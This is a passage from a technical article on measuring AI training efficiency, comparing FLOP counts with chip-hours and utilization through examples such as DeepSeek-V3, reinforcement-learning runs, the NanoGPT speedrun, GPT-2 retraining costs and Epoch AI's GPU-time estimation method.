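The company uses 40% fewer chip-hours, but its FLOP per chip-hour falls by a third. An engineering team with a utilization target would have a reason to reject the model that needs fewer chip-hours.

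On the same chips, the new run takes this fraction of the old run's time:

H₂ / H₁ = (F₂ / F₁) / (U₂ / U₁)

The switch saves time as long as compute falls by a larger factor than utilization. In this example, the new model would take more chip-hours than the old one only if utilization fell below 18%.

In NVIDIA's H100 benchmarks, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3 had only 0.59 times the utilization of the dense Llama 3 405B. With utilization that much lower, a mixture-of-experts model would have to cut compute by more than 41% to save any chip-hours. A model that needed 40% of the compute, as in DeepSeek's comparison with LLaMA2 7B, would still save about a third of them.

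### Fewer operations but no less time

Counting only operations can lead to the opposite mistake, because a network that needs fewer operations can still take longer. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) scaled up an image-recognition network by either adding layers or widening each layer, and kept the other settings fixed. They measured both kinds of network on 64 of Google's TPU v3 chips.

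A narrow network with 32 layers needed 2.98 billion FLOP per image and reached 58.8% accuracy on ImageNet. A wider one with 12 layers needed 4.44 billion and reached 58.3%. The deep network used a third fewer operations but took 0.43 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.35 for the wide one. Each layer can start only after the one before it finishes, so a deep, narrow network gives the chip less work to do in parallel.

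These times may cover only the forward pass, so they don't show exact training times. But the deep network clearly wasn't faster, despite using fewer operations. Comparing FLOP per unit of time would favour the wide network, which was faster, but in the dense and mixture-of-experts example it favoured the more expensive run. Because the ratio can favour either the better or the worse option, only the time needed to reach a fixed result shows which is more efficient.

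Other techniques have the same problem. Dehghani and colleagues cite a method that splits large matrices into smaller ones. It can remove 75% of a network's operations yet run slower on GPUs, because their software works best on single large multiplications. Setting most of a network's parameters to zero can also greatly reduce its operations without an equal gain in speed, because chips process scattered zeros inefficiently.

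This also affects the 44-fold gain from AlexNet to EfficientNet-b0, which Hernandez and Brown measured in operations. The designers of EfficientNet searched for networks with few FLOP. Dehghani and colleagues found that EfficientNets process images more slowly than two other network families with similar FLOP counts, so the saving in chip-hours on the same hardware was probably smaller than 44-fold.

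### Compute outside the final run

Even an exact count for the final run is a poor guide to the compute used to develop a model. DeepSeek states that its total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, which includes later training stages, leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Its report describes eight trial runs for the two methods mentioned above. By the six-operations rule, they used about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 11% of the compute of the final pre-training run. DeepSeek chose to publish only these experiments in detail, so its research certainly used more compute in total.

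Published totals suggest that experiments can use more GPU-hours than the final run. Olmo 3's experiments and failed runs took 4.6 GPU-hours for every GPU-hour of final training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and whose largest run took 100,000. That study was designed to compare methods, so one would expect experiments to make up a high share of the total.

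Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, also takes compute to produce. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, which takes a third of the compute of training on that token if the two models are the same size. Generation therefore adds a third to the training compute if the developer keeps every token, and four thirds if the developer discards three out of every four.

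In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of another, often larger, model. If the teacher had 288 billion active parameters, like Llama 4 Behemoth, and the student 17 billion, like Llama 4 Maverick, running the teacher once on each training token would take 5.6 times as many operations as training the student. The developer can avoid some of this computation by storing the teacher's outputs and reusing them. The student's FLOP count would exclude the operations used to train and run the teacher.

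After pre-training, DeepSeek-V3 also learned to reason better from examples generated by an internal version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. The reported total of 2.788 million GPU-hours includes only 5,000 for this final stage. Khatri and colleagues give 100,000 H800-hours for training R1-Zero, a closely related reasoning model, by reinforcement learning. That is 20 times as much as the whole final stage for DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that the reported total leaves out much of the GPU time behind its reasoning ability.

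### The cost of running the finished model

Running a model for its users (inference) also takes hardware time, and the design chosen for training largely determines how much. Dehghani and colleagues cite 2019 estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that inference made up 80–90% of machine-learning work. The estimates predate today's language models and come from companies that sell chips or cloud computing, so the current share may be quite different.

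Language model inference needs only the forward pass, so it has used as much compute as training once the model has processed three times its training tokens. By this estimate, DeepSeek-V3 would reach that point after 44 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 405B after 47 trillion. But Llama uses eleven times as many operations per token as DeepSeek-V3, and the two models' nearly equal FLOP per GPU-hour does not reflect this difference.

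DeepSeek-V3's cost advantage is probably smaller than elevenfold. All 671 billion parameters have to be in memory even though each token uses only 37 billion of them. DeepSeek generates answers on groups of at least 320 GPUs, with most GPUs holding a single expert in each layer. Such a system is economical only with enough users to keep that many GPUs busy.

### Why reinforcement learning has low utilization

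Reinforcement learning adds inference to training. The model generates answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of reasoning models use reinforcement learning heavily, and generating the answers can take more hardware time than training on them.

A model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip must read all the active parameters from memory. In a 16-bit format, each parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, or one operation per byte. The GB200 must perform about 310 operations per byte to reach its peak rate, so writing a single answer would use about 0.3% of that rate.

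Writing many answers at once helps, since the chip can use each parameter for all of them after reading it once. But attention also needs stored data about the earlier tokens in each answer, known as the KV cache, and the chip has to read this separately for every answer. A model such as Llama 3.1 8B stores about 0.13 megabytes per token. Suppose a GB200 is writing 64 answers that have reached an average of 7,000 tokens:

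- The parameters take up 16 gigabytes and the KV cache 59 gigabytes.
- Reading both at 8 terabytes per second takes 9.3 milliseconds.
- The arithmetic would take 0.5 milliseconds at the peak rate.

Utilization is then about 5%. Adding more answers would raise it only a little, because the cache grows with every answer and soon fills the memory. DeepSeek describes the same limit for DeepSeek-V3. When the model generates text, each expert usually handles no more than 256 tokens at a time, and memory access is the bottleneck.

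In Khatri and colleagues' run, 64 of the 80 GB200s wrote answers and the other 16 updated the model. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the model trained once on every token it wrote, four-fifths of the GPUs did about a quarter of the arithmetic, and each worked at roughly a twelfth of the rate of a training GPU.

Their figures also give an upper estimate of utilization. In most runs, about 1,000 training steps took 1,500 GPU-hours, and each step used 768 answers from a model with eight billion parameters. If every answer and its prompt filled the maximum of 16,384 tokens, each step would take 8.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That works out to 149 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 6% of the GB200's 16-bit peak. Including attention could raise the estimate to about 9% at that length, but many answers were presumably shorter, so actual utilization was probably lower.

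A FLOP count can greatly understate how much hardware time reinforcement learning takes. R1-Zero's 100,000 hours were 3.75% of the hours for pre-training DeepSeek-V3. If reinforcement learning ran at 5% of the 16-bit peak and pre-training at 35%, reinforcement learning would use about 0.5% as much compute as pre-training.

### Reinforcement learning measured in GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues avoid the problem by using GPU-hours as their measure of compute. They wanted to predict how well a method would perform in a long run from the early part of that run. Most of their experiments trained the eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with answers that software could check. Every 100 steps, they had the model answer 1,000 problems that it hadn't trained on, 16 times each, and recorded the share of correct answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

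R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the share of correct answers after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the limit that R approaches as C grows. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

For their combined method, ScaleRL, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run predicted the next 50,000 well, with a ceiling of 0.645. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, which would mean the model eventually solved every problem. Three repeated runs of a smaller experiment gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other. These results are good evidence that stable methods are predictable on one kind of problem, but the longest prediction rests on a single run.

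The fitted values show why no single number can describe the efficiency of a method.

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to half the gain (C_mid) | Steepness (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Larger batch | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Longer answers | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

According to the fitted curve, after 5,000 GPU-hours the run with standard settings had made 79% of its eventual gain, and the run with the larger batch had made only 21%. Someone who stopped there would choose the standard settings, even though the larger batch eventually leads to a better model.

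The researchers found that some choices raise the ceiling while others mainly affect how quickly a run approaches it. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of an early version from 0.52 to 0.61. The change slightly increases the work per token, so an operation count would include the extra work but not the higher ceiling. However, it made little difference in the full ScaleRL method, at least for the smaller model. When the researchers removed one component of ScaleRL at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each, the ceilings mostly stayed within the margin of error, and the runs differed mainly in how quickly they approached them.

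Efficiency measured in GPU-hours also improves when chips spend less time idle. PipelineRL sends each new version of the model to the GPUs that write answers as soon as it is ready, instead of waiting for a whole round of training to finish. In one comparison, it reached a similar ceiling considerably faster. The paper attributes this to less idle time, and suggests that the model also learns better from answers written by a more recent version of itself. GPU-hours reflect both effects but don't separate them.

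GPU-hours, like FLOP counts, leave out earlier stages of training when they cover only the final run. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, overtook the eight-billion-parameter model using one-sixth as many GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. That comparison excludes the GPU-hours used to pre-train each model.

### When the chips change

GPU-hours from different chips have to be converted before they can be compared. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 258,048 H800-hours for the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model with 46 billion active parameters. That is exactly 512 GPUs for 21 days, so the figure presumably counts reserved time. The largest ScaleRL run took far fewer hours, 100,000, but it used GB200s, which have about 2.5 times the H800's peak rate. Those hours equal about 253,000 H800-hours when converted by peak rate, so the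 two runs look almost the same size.

Conversion by peak rate leaves out memory speed, which limits most of the work here. NVIDIA's H200 has the same peak rate as the H100, so an hour on either counts the same, but the H200 can read memory about 1.4 times as fast, at 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. If a run on H100s spends 80% of its GPU-hours writing answers, at a speed limited only by how fast the GPUs read memory, the same run on H200s would need 0.8 × (3.35 / 4.8) + 0.2 = 0.76 times as many GPU-hours. This assumes the GPUs are divided in the best proportion between writing answers and the rest of the work.

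Some of Khatri and colleagues' results should carry over to different chips better than others. If a new chip speeds up the whole run by the same factor, C_mid falls by that factor, while the ceiling A and the steepness B stay the same. A ceiling of 0.645 should therefore hold on other hardware, provided that the change doesn't affect how the model learns. The steepness is less certain. If answers grow longer during training, memory becomes a tighter limit as the run proceeds, and a chip with faster memory would speed up the later part more than the beginning, changing the curve's shape as well as its position. To convert the results properly, a researcher would need the number of tokens written and trained on at each point, along with the GPU-hours for each task.

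## Measuring hardware time to a fixed result

To account for model quality, one can choose a target result, such as a test score, and measure the chip-hours a training run takes to reach it.

On fixed hardware, the gain from one run to another splits exactly into two factors. Let F be a run's training compute and R its average FLOP/s over the whole run:

old time / new time = (old F / new F) × (new R / old R)

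The first factor is the gain from needing fewer operations, and the second is the gain from performing them faster. The formula uses FLOP/s instead of utilization because a smaller number format can speed up a run while lowering its utilization.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the least time on eight H100s. Contestants train on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not train on. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 27.

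The target comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in 2024 trained a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a post by one of the contestants, gives his training time as the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100s.

| Date | Time to a loss of 3.28 | GPU-hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 6.0 | 1× |
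| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 0.40 | 15× |
| Late 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 0.31 | 19× |
| March 2026 | 85.6 seconds | 0.19 | 32× |
| June 2026 | 77.5 seconds | 0.17 | 35× |

The last time comes from Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). Recursive, a company that builds automated research systems, says its system took 2.2 seconds off the previous best of 79.7 seconds.

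METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026 and used an AI assistant to sort them by where the idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, ideas adapted from earlier work sped it up by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest sped it up by a further factor of only 1.6. Most of the first 20 records updated a 2019 design.

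### Fewer operations or faster chips

Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* splits the contest's gain into the two factors. Non-FLOP improvements, which made the chips work faster, account for only about 1.1× over the whole contest. Since training became about 31 times as fast by March 2026, the number of operations must have fallen by a factor of about 28. The rules hold the model to roughly 124 million active parameters, so most of that reduction must come from reaching the target with fewer tokens.

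Gundlach estimates that FLOP efficiency improved by 1.61× a year. This rate spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 (1.61⁷ ≈ 28), although the contest began only in 2024. Over the contest's 22 months, the same gain would be about 6× a year. The longer period is reasonable for ideas that other researchers had published since GPT-2. But using it assumes that Karpathy's 2024 baseline used operations no more efficiently than OpenAI did in 2019, and the resulting rate is a poor measure of how quickly contestants can improve a neglected design.

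The 1.1× non-FLOP gain is sensitive to errors in the FLOP estimates. Contestants measure the times, but Gundlach estimated the FLOP by asking two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, to work out the tokens and operations of each record. The non-FLOP gain is the total speedup divided by the estimated reduction in FLOP. If that estimate were 20% too high, the gain would be 1.3× instead of 1.1×.

Errors of that size are easy to make, because the operations in the winning runs are hard to count. In late 2025 the longest attention window grew from 384 to 1,408 tokens during training, so the number of operations per token changed too. Many of the runs also use Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that turns the results of the backward pass into changes to the parameters). Muon performs matrix multiplications that the rule of six operations per parameter leaves out. One contestant saved about a second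 by writing a kernel that nearly halves the arithmetic in part of Muon. That saving appears as fewer FLOP if the count includes Muon's operations, and as more FLOP/s if it doesn't.

Engineers also seem to have contributed more than 1.1×. Byrnes mentions in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that contestants gained 9% in 2024 just by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library they use, which alone would account for nearly all of the 1.1×. The contestant's post lists 16 changes from three months of 2025 with a rough saving for each, and the engineering changes add up to about 9 of the 28 seconds saved. Its "machine learning" list also includes gains in speed, such as updating the table of token representations only every other step, which halves how often the GPUs have to exchange that data.

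If both the 1.1× and these reports are roughly right, other changes must have slowed the arithmetic. Muon is a likely cause, since it has to gather all the data for updating a matrix onto a single GPU. The 1.1× is then a net figure that understates the engineers' work, just as flat utilization does when a cluster grows.

### How far the result carries over

Karpathy's baseline left little room for faster arithmetic. It already used fused kernels and FlashAttention. Gundlach notes that Karpathy's small model needed just under 10 billion tokens to match GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most likely ending to a short passage. If the 45-minute run processed 10 billion tokens, it used 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at about 344 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. Training with 16-bit arithmetic could therefore be at most 2.9 times as fast.

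A cruder baseline gives a very different split between fewer operations and faster arithmetic. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training has become 707 times as fast on fixed hardware since the original GPT-2, including gains from 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention. METR adds that Whitfill and Gundlach arrive at similar rates for FLOP efficiency, around 1.6–1.7× a year. At 1.65× a year, fewer operations would account for a factor of 33 over seven years, which leaves a factor of about 21 for faster arithmetic. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in how badly the old software would run on a modern chip.

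In a contest for a different kind of model, training time also fell by more than the amount of data did. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a race to train nanoTabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data, to a fixed score on one NVIDIA L40S. The record fell from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81-fold speed-up, while the number of training datasets fell 22-fold. The remaining factor of 3.7 must come from processing each dataset faster, through less arithmetic or higher FLOP/s.

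The small scale of the NanoGPT speedrun limits what it can measure. Its model fits on one GPU and its eight GPUs share a fast connection, so the contestants never face the network delays and idle pipeline stages that lower utilization on large clusters. Gundlach points out that much engineering work makes larger models possible, by saving memory or spreading a model over many chips. The speedrun doesn't measure the benefit of that work because its model is so small.

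The reductions in operations may carry over better to larger models. Gundlach finds similar gains for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though the gains are slightly larger for the smaller model. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model is hundreds of times smaller than the largest models. Developers have used Muon in much larger models, including GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, but Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the ideas are unlikely to scale.

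Some changes are so specific to one server that they might not help on another. The model has a few dozen single numbers that weight its internal connections, and contestants made training about 1.5 seconds faster by changing how many there were from 64 to 56 or 72. They suspect the speedup comes from how eight GPUs divide the numbers and read them from memory. Gains like this count under the contest's rules, but they presumably inflate any rate of progress calculated from its results.

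Random variation matters too, now that records improve by a second or two, because a contestant who keeps the best of many noisy times can seem to improve without writing a faster program. In July 2026, METR had several AI agents try to beat the record of 85.6 seconds, and its own reruns of that record were slightly slower because of noise and differences between machines. Two of the older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their improvements disappeared when METR tested their final programs again.

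### The cost of training GPT-2 again

Comparisons with the original GPT-2 cover a longer period and usually measure cost in dollars, so they include changes in the price of hardware. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), estimates that training GPT-2's largest version in 2019 cost about $43,000, for 32 TPU v3s at $8 an hour each over 168 hours. In January 2026 his nanochat, a small open training program, reached a higher score than GPT-2 in 3.04 hours on eight H100s for about $73, a 600-fold reduction in cost.

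Byrnes suggests how the 600 might divide:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimization) × 8 (better data)

"Optimization" here means making the program run faster on a given chip. Byrnes takes the hardware factor from Epoch AI's estimate that operations per dollar grow by 30% a year, which compounds to 6.3 over seven years. He offers the other three factors as a plausible story that he has not checked in detail. The 8 also equals 600 divided by the other three factors, so the product coming to 600 is not evidence for any of them.

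Published figures allow a partial check. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and 10,949 seconds for the January run. These figures work out to 494 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 50% of the H100's 16-bit peak.

For GPT-2, Gundlach gives a peak of 420 TFLOP/s for the TPU v3 device that cost $8 an hour. That device was a board with four chips, so Karpathy's "32 chips" were presumably 32 boards, which could have performed 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 168 hours at full speed. Gundlach repeats Karpathy's figure of 100 billion training tokens. Training 1.5 billion parameters on that many tokens takes 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which gives a utilization of 11%.

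The table sets Byrnes' factors beside this calculation and then repeats it for 180 billion tokens.

| Factor | Byrnes | If GPT-2 used 100 billion tokens | If GPT-2 used 180 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| More peak FLOP per dollar | 6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Higher utilization | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Fewer operations | 40 (5 × 8) | 21 | 37 |
| Product | 600 | 590 | 590 |

The hardware factor holds up well, given the list prices. The other two factors depend on how many tokens GPT-2 was trained on, which OpenAI never published. A higher token count would mean that GPT-2 used more compute in its 168 hours and kept its chips busier, so the estimated reduction in compute would be larger and the utilization gain smaller. With 180 billion tokens, the result is close to Byrnes' guess. Gundlach thinks the true count could be three times higher or lower than 100 billion. That would put the utilization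 gain between 1.5× and over 13×, though the upper end would mean that OpenAI used less than 4% of its chips' peak performance.

Gundlach uses an earlier replication to calculate how much utilization contributed. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* reports that Karpathy trained the same model in 2024 on eight H100s, which together cost $28 an hour. Gundlach starts from a 2019 cost of $43,000–50,000 and divides by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer operations. The result is roughly 2.25 times Karpathy's $672, and Gundlach attributes this remaining factor to utilization and other non-FLOP gains.

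In his worked example, $50,000 / 10 / 3 is $1,667, and dividing by $672 gives 2.5 rather than 2.25. Starting from $43,000 would give 2.1, so 2.25 is within his range. A more serious problem is the factor of 10 for hardware, which comes from an H100 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s. That is the dense 8-bit rate, or the sparse 16-bit one. Assuming Karpathy's run used ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the correct peak is 989 TFLOP/s, so hardware improved by a factor of about 5.5 and the remaining factor rises to between 3.9 and 4.5.

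This agrees with the 4.5 in the table but supports it only weakly, because both calculations assume 100 billion tokens for GPT-2. Gundlach warns that errors in the prices and token counts could make the true factor anything from negligible to fairly large.

These calculations don't separate the two sources of the reduction in operations, better algorithms and better data. Karpathy matched GPT-2's HellaSwag score with under 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational text. The apparent 3–4-fold gain from data may overstate the benefit of better text, because GPT-2 was probably trained on the same text many times. That repetition wastes compute, and OpenAI could have avoided it without better text. Gundlach suspects that data quality alone contributed a factor of 2 to 4, at most half of Byrnes' figure.

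### An estimate for GPT-3

Nobody has published a comparable rerun of GPT-3, so estimates of what retraining it would take depend on judgement. One forum estimate from the start of 2024 was that OpenAI would need 170 times less compute and 413 times less hardware time than in 2020 to train an equally capable model on H100s. The hardware-time figure converts V100-hours to H100-hours using the chips' peak 16-bit rates.

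The author, who does not train models professionally, assigned a probability range to each source of improvement and multiplied random draws from all those ranges.

| Source of improvement | Assumed range |
|---|---|
| Better Transformer design and training recipe | 1.25–6× |
| Mixture of experts | 1.25–5× |
| Unpublished methods at OpenAI | 1.5–13× |
| Better balance between model size and data | 1.5–4.5× |
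| Better data | 1–6× |
| Higher utilization and smaller number formats | 1.7–3.3× |

The mixture-of-experts range is meant to contain the true value with 90% probability, and the others with 80%. Some ranges have fairly solid evidence. For example, GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, and later scaling formulas imply that a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 610 billion tokens would have done slightly better with about a third of the compute. But the range for unpublished methods is based on indirect evidence, such as how long competitors took to catch up. Leaving it out would lower the 170 to perhaps 40 or 50.

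The first five rows reduce compute, and the last reduces only the time it takes. The last row therefore accounts for the factor of 2.4 between 170 and 413. GPT-3 ran at 19.6% of its chips' peak, so the estimate implies running at 19.6% × 2.4, or about 48%, of the H100's 16-bit peak. Moving to 8-bit arithmetic could account for part of that increase.

A rate of 48% looks optimistic for a mixture-of-experts model, since the two such models in NVIDIA's 2026 H100 benchmarks ran at 32% and 38% of the 16-bit peak. At those rates, 170 times less compute would mean roughly 280 to 330 times less hardware time. This adjustment is small compared with the uncertainty in the 170-fold figure.

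### How the target changes the answer

Comparing training runs at a fixed result is fair only for that result. The efficiency gain Hernandez and Brown found for image networks depended on the accuracy they chose, and there are many more possible targets for language models.

Validation loss is a precise target, but it depends on the text used to measure it. The NanoGPT speedrun fixes both the text and the target loss, so contestants can't gain by finding better data. nanochat instead requires a run to beat GPT-2's score of 0.256525 on CORE, which combines 22 tests, and lets contestants choose the data and model size. Its record time fell by 41% in under six weeks in 2026.

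| Date | Main change | Hours on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | First record | 3.04 |
| 2 February | 8-bit arithmetic | 2.91 |
| 5 February | Larger batch | 2.76 |
| 3 March | New training data | 2.02 |
| 9 March | Changes found by an automated research program | 1.80 |

At the same $24 an hour for eight H100s, the last run would cost about $43, a thousandth of the estimated cost of GPT-2. Replacing the FineWeb-Edu dataset with NVIDIA's ClimbMix gave the largest single speedup, making training 1.37 times as fast. A contest with fixed data would have excluded that gain. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubled the chips' peak rate but shortened the run by only 4%, partly because each training step improved the model slightly less.

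A disadvantage of using a test score as the target is that it varies between runs. Karpathy ran the 3 March recipe seven times, and CORE ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Three runs missed the target. The average of all seven beat it by 0.0006, but that average is uncertain by about 0.002, so 2.02 hours may be slightly too short to reach the target on average. Loss varies less between runs, but it stopped being comparable with the earlier records when the data changed. nanochat used both measures for the next record. The average CORE score of 0.269 would have allowed a shorter run, but the loss was only just better than in the previous record, so Karpathy didn't shorten the training further.

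The model's size also matters. On HellaSwag, Karpathy's small model needed about 10 times fewer tokens than Gundlach assumes for the original, compared with 3–4 times fewer for the largest version. The kind of test can matter even more. Training on text with a lot of code will save more compute in reaching a given programming score than in reaching a given general knowledge score.

Some contests fix the hardware time and compare the results. Recursive describes one in which a model trains for five minutes on a single GPU and the lowest loss wins. Its system lowered the loss by 2.8%, from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte of text. Recursive also reports that the system reached a given loss 1.3 times as fast. The same improvement looks larger as a speed-up than as a reduction in loss. The speed-up that corresponds to a given reduction in loss changes along the training curve, because each further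 reduction takes longer than the last.

A larger time budget can also favour different methods. Q Labs runs the NanoGPT Slowrun, where contestants get a fixed amount of data and compete for the lowest loss. Its tracks have different compute limits, including one with almost no limit, and the approaches differ considerably between them. When data is scarce and time is plentiful, a method that learns more from each token can win even if it is far too slow for the speedrun.

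Counting training steps removes hardware from the measurement. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a separate track in which contestants change mainly the optimizer and try to reach the target loss in as few steps as possible. Two AI agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, and one of them lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. This 2% reduction in steps saves hardware time only if the time per step rises by less than about 2%. The record also doesn't count the roughly 14,000 H200-hours used in the search.

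## Estimating training compute from hardware time

Contestants in a speedrun can publish their code and their times. Someone studying a large commercial model often knows only which chips the developer used and for how long. To estimate the training compute from that, they have to assume a utilization:

Training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak rate × assumed utilization

### A worked example

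Epoch AI demonstrates this GPU-time method on ImageGPT, OpenAI's image model. OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it had trained the iGPT-L version for roughly 2,500 V100-days, but didn't give the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, because a large company training a large model has good reason to use the faster format. The V100's peak rate is then 125 TFLOP/s. Epoch AI would normally assume 30–40% utilization, but it chose 30% because a V100 comes near its 16-bit peak only when the network's matrices have suitable dimensions.

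2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Two of these inputs are guesses, and a wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error than a wrong guess about utilization. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, which its developers trained for a week on one V100. They didn't report the format or whether they used the chip's special units for matrix multiplication, so the compute estimate is uncertain by a factor of four.

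When a paper doesn't name the number format, Epoch AI's early guide recommends assuming 32-bit for work before 2019 and 16-bit for large models from companies. When a paper doesn't name the chip either, the guide substitutes the average peak rate of the chips in that year's papers. Academic runs are harder to guess. Epoch AI asked a couple of PhD students how they optimized their training, and reported that they usually just started the run and waited.

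### When to count operations instead

Epoch AI prefers to count operations whenever a developer discloses the model's design and the amount of training data, because multiplying parameters by tokens by six requires no utilization figure. It uses the GPU-time method when developers keep those details secret or the design is too complicated to count operations layer by layer.

When both methods are possible, Epoch AI recommends using both as a check. For the few models it checked this way, the two estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7. That is reassuring, but the developers of those models had disclosed an unusual amount of information. For a secretive developer, the chip count and training time may be guesses too.

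Operation counts can also be wrong. In one example, Epoch AI counts 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the network from the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. This appears to be the Transformer (Big) that Patterson and colleagues studied, and their measured rate and time on P100s give 1.61 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2.3 times as much. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI mistakenly treats the input to each attention head (one of the parallel comparisons in a layer) as 64 numbers wide, when each head reads all 1,024 numbers in a token's list. Correcting this raises the count to about 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and reduces the gap to a factor of 1.7.

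### Where the default rates come from

Epoch AI's early guide suggests a utilization of 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. Its current documentation gives 30–50% as typical of large distributed runs. If a developer doesn't report utilization, Epoch AI now estimates it from comparable models from around the same time.

The evidence for the early defaults was mixed. Epoch AI's own tests of image networks on single GPUs found utilization from 30% to 75%. OpenAI had assumed 33% in an earlier study of compute trends. Google reported 56.5% for its language model LaMDA, and researchers from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft reported 43–52%. If the last range comes from the Megatron benchmarks that counted recomputation, the equivalent range in model FLOPs is 32–39%, much closer to the 30% default.

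The current range fits dense models trained in 16-bit formats fairly well, but it fits many newer runs badly. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, averaged about 35% over all its GPU-hours. Reflection's Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, averaged about 14% over its reserved hours, so even the bottom of the range would overstate its compute by a factor of 2.1.

Formats with fewer bits cause another problem. For example, DeepSeek reported 2.664 million H800-hours of pre-training for DeepSeek-V3, and counting operations gives 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows what the GPU-time method gives instead.

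| Assumed utilization | FLOP, using the 16-bit peak | FLOP, using the 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 40% | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 50% | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, so the 8-bit peak is the proper one to use. With the usual utilization rates, however, it gives an estimate 1.7 to 2.9 times the correct value, while the 16-bit peak gives one between 13% too low and 44% too high. Those rates come mainly from 16-bit runs, so an analyst who uses the 8-bit peak also has to assume lower utilization.

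### Why the estimate can't reveal utilization

The ImageGPT estimate is useful as an estimate of compute. It is useless for judging how efficiently OpenAI trained the model. Dividing it by the 60,000 V100-hours gives

8.1 × 10²¹ / 60,000 = 1.35 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per GPU-hour

which is just 3,600 × 0.30 × 125 × 10¹². The GPU-hours have cancelled, and what remains is Epoch AI's assumption multiplied by NVIDIA's specification. If OpenAI's chips had stood idle for half of those 2,500 days, the result would be the same.

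This also affects trends. Suppose a researcher calculates FLOP per chip-hour for hundreds of models whose compute was estimated with the GPU-time method. If the dataset's analysts assumed the same utilization for every model, the series will rise exactly as fast as peak rates do. If they assumed higher utilization for later models, the series will rise faster than peak rates, but only because of that assumption.

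Estimating a training run's compute, chip-hours or utilization requires independent figures for the other two. Meta published a parameter count, a token count and total GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, so its 35% utilization can be calculated from independent figures. For GPT-3, the compute and speed were independent, but Patterson and colleagues calculated the training time from them. Anyone using a dataset therefore has to check where both the hours and the compute came from.

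Epoch AI's database has a field called "Training compute estimation method". Epoch AI recommends using this field to remove models whose compute it inferred from benchmark scores before studying how scores depend on compute, because the analysis would otherwise be circular. Anyone studying FLOP per chip-hour should remove estimates based on hardware time for the same reason.

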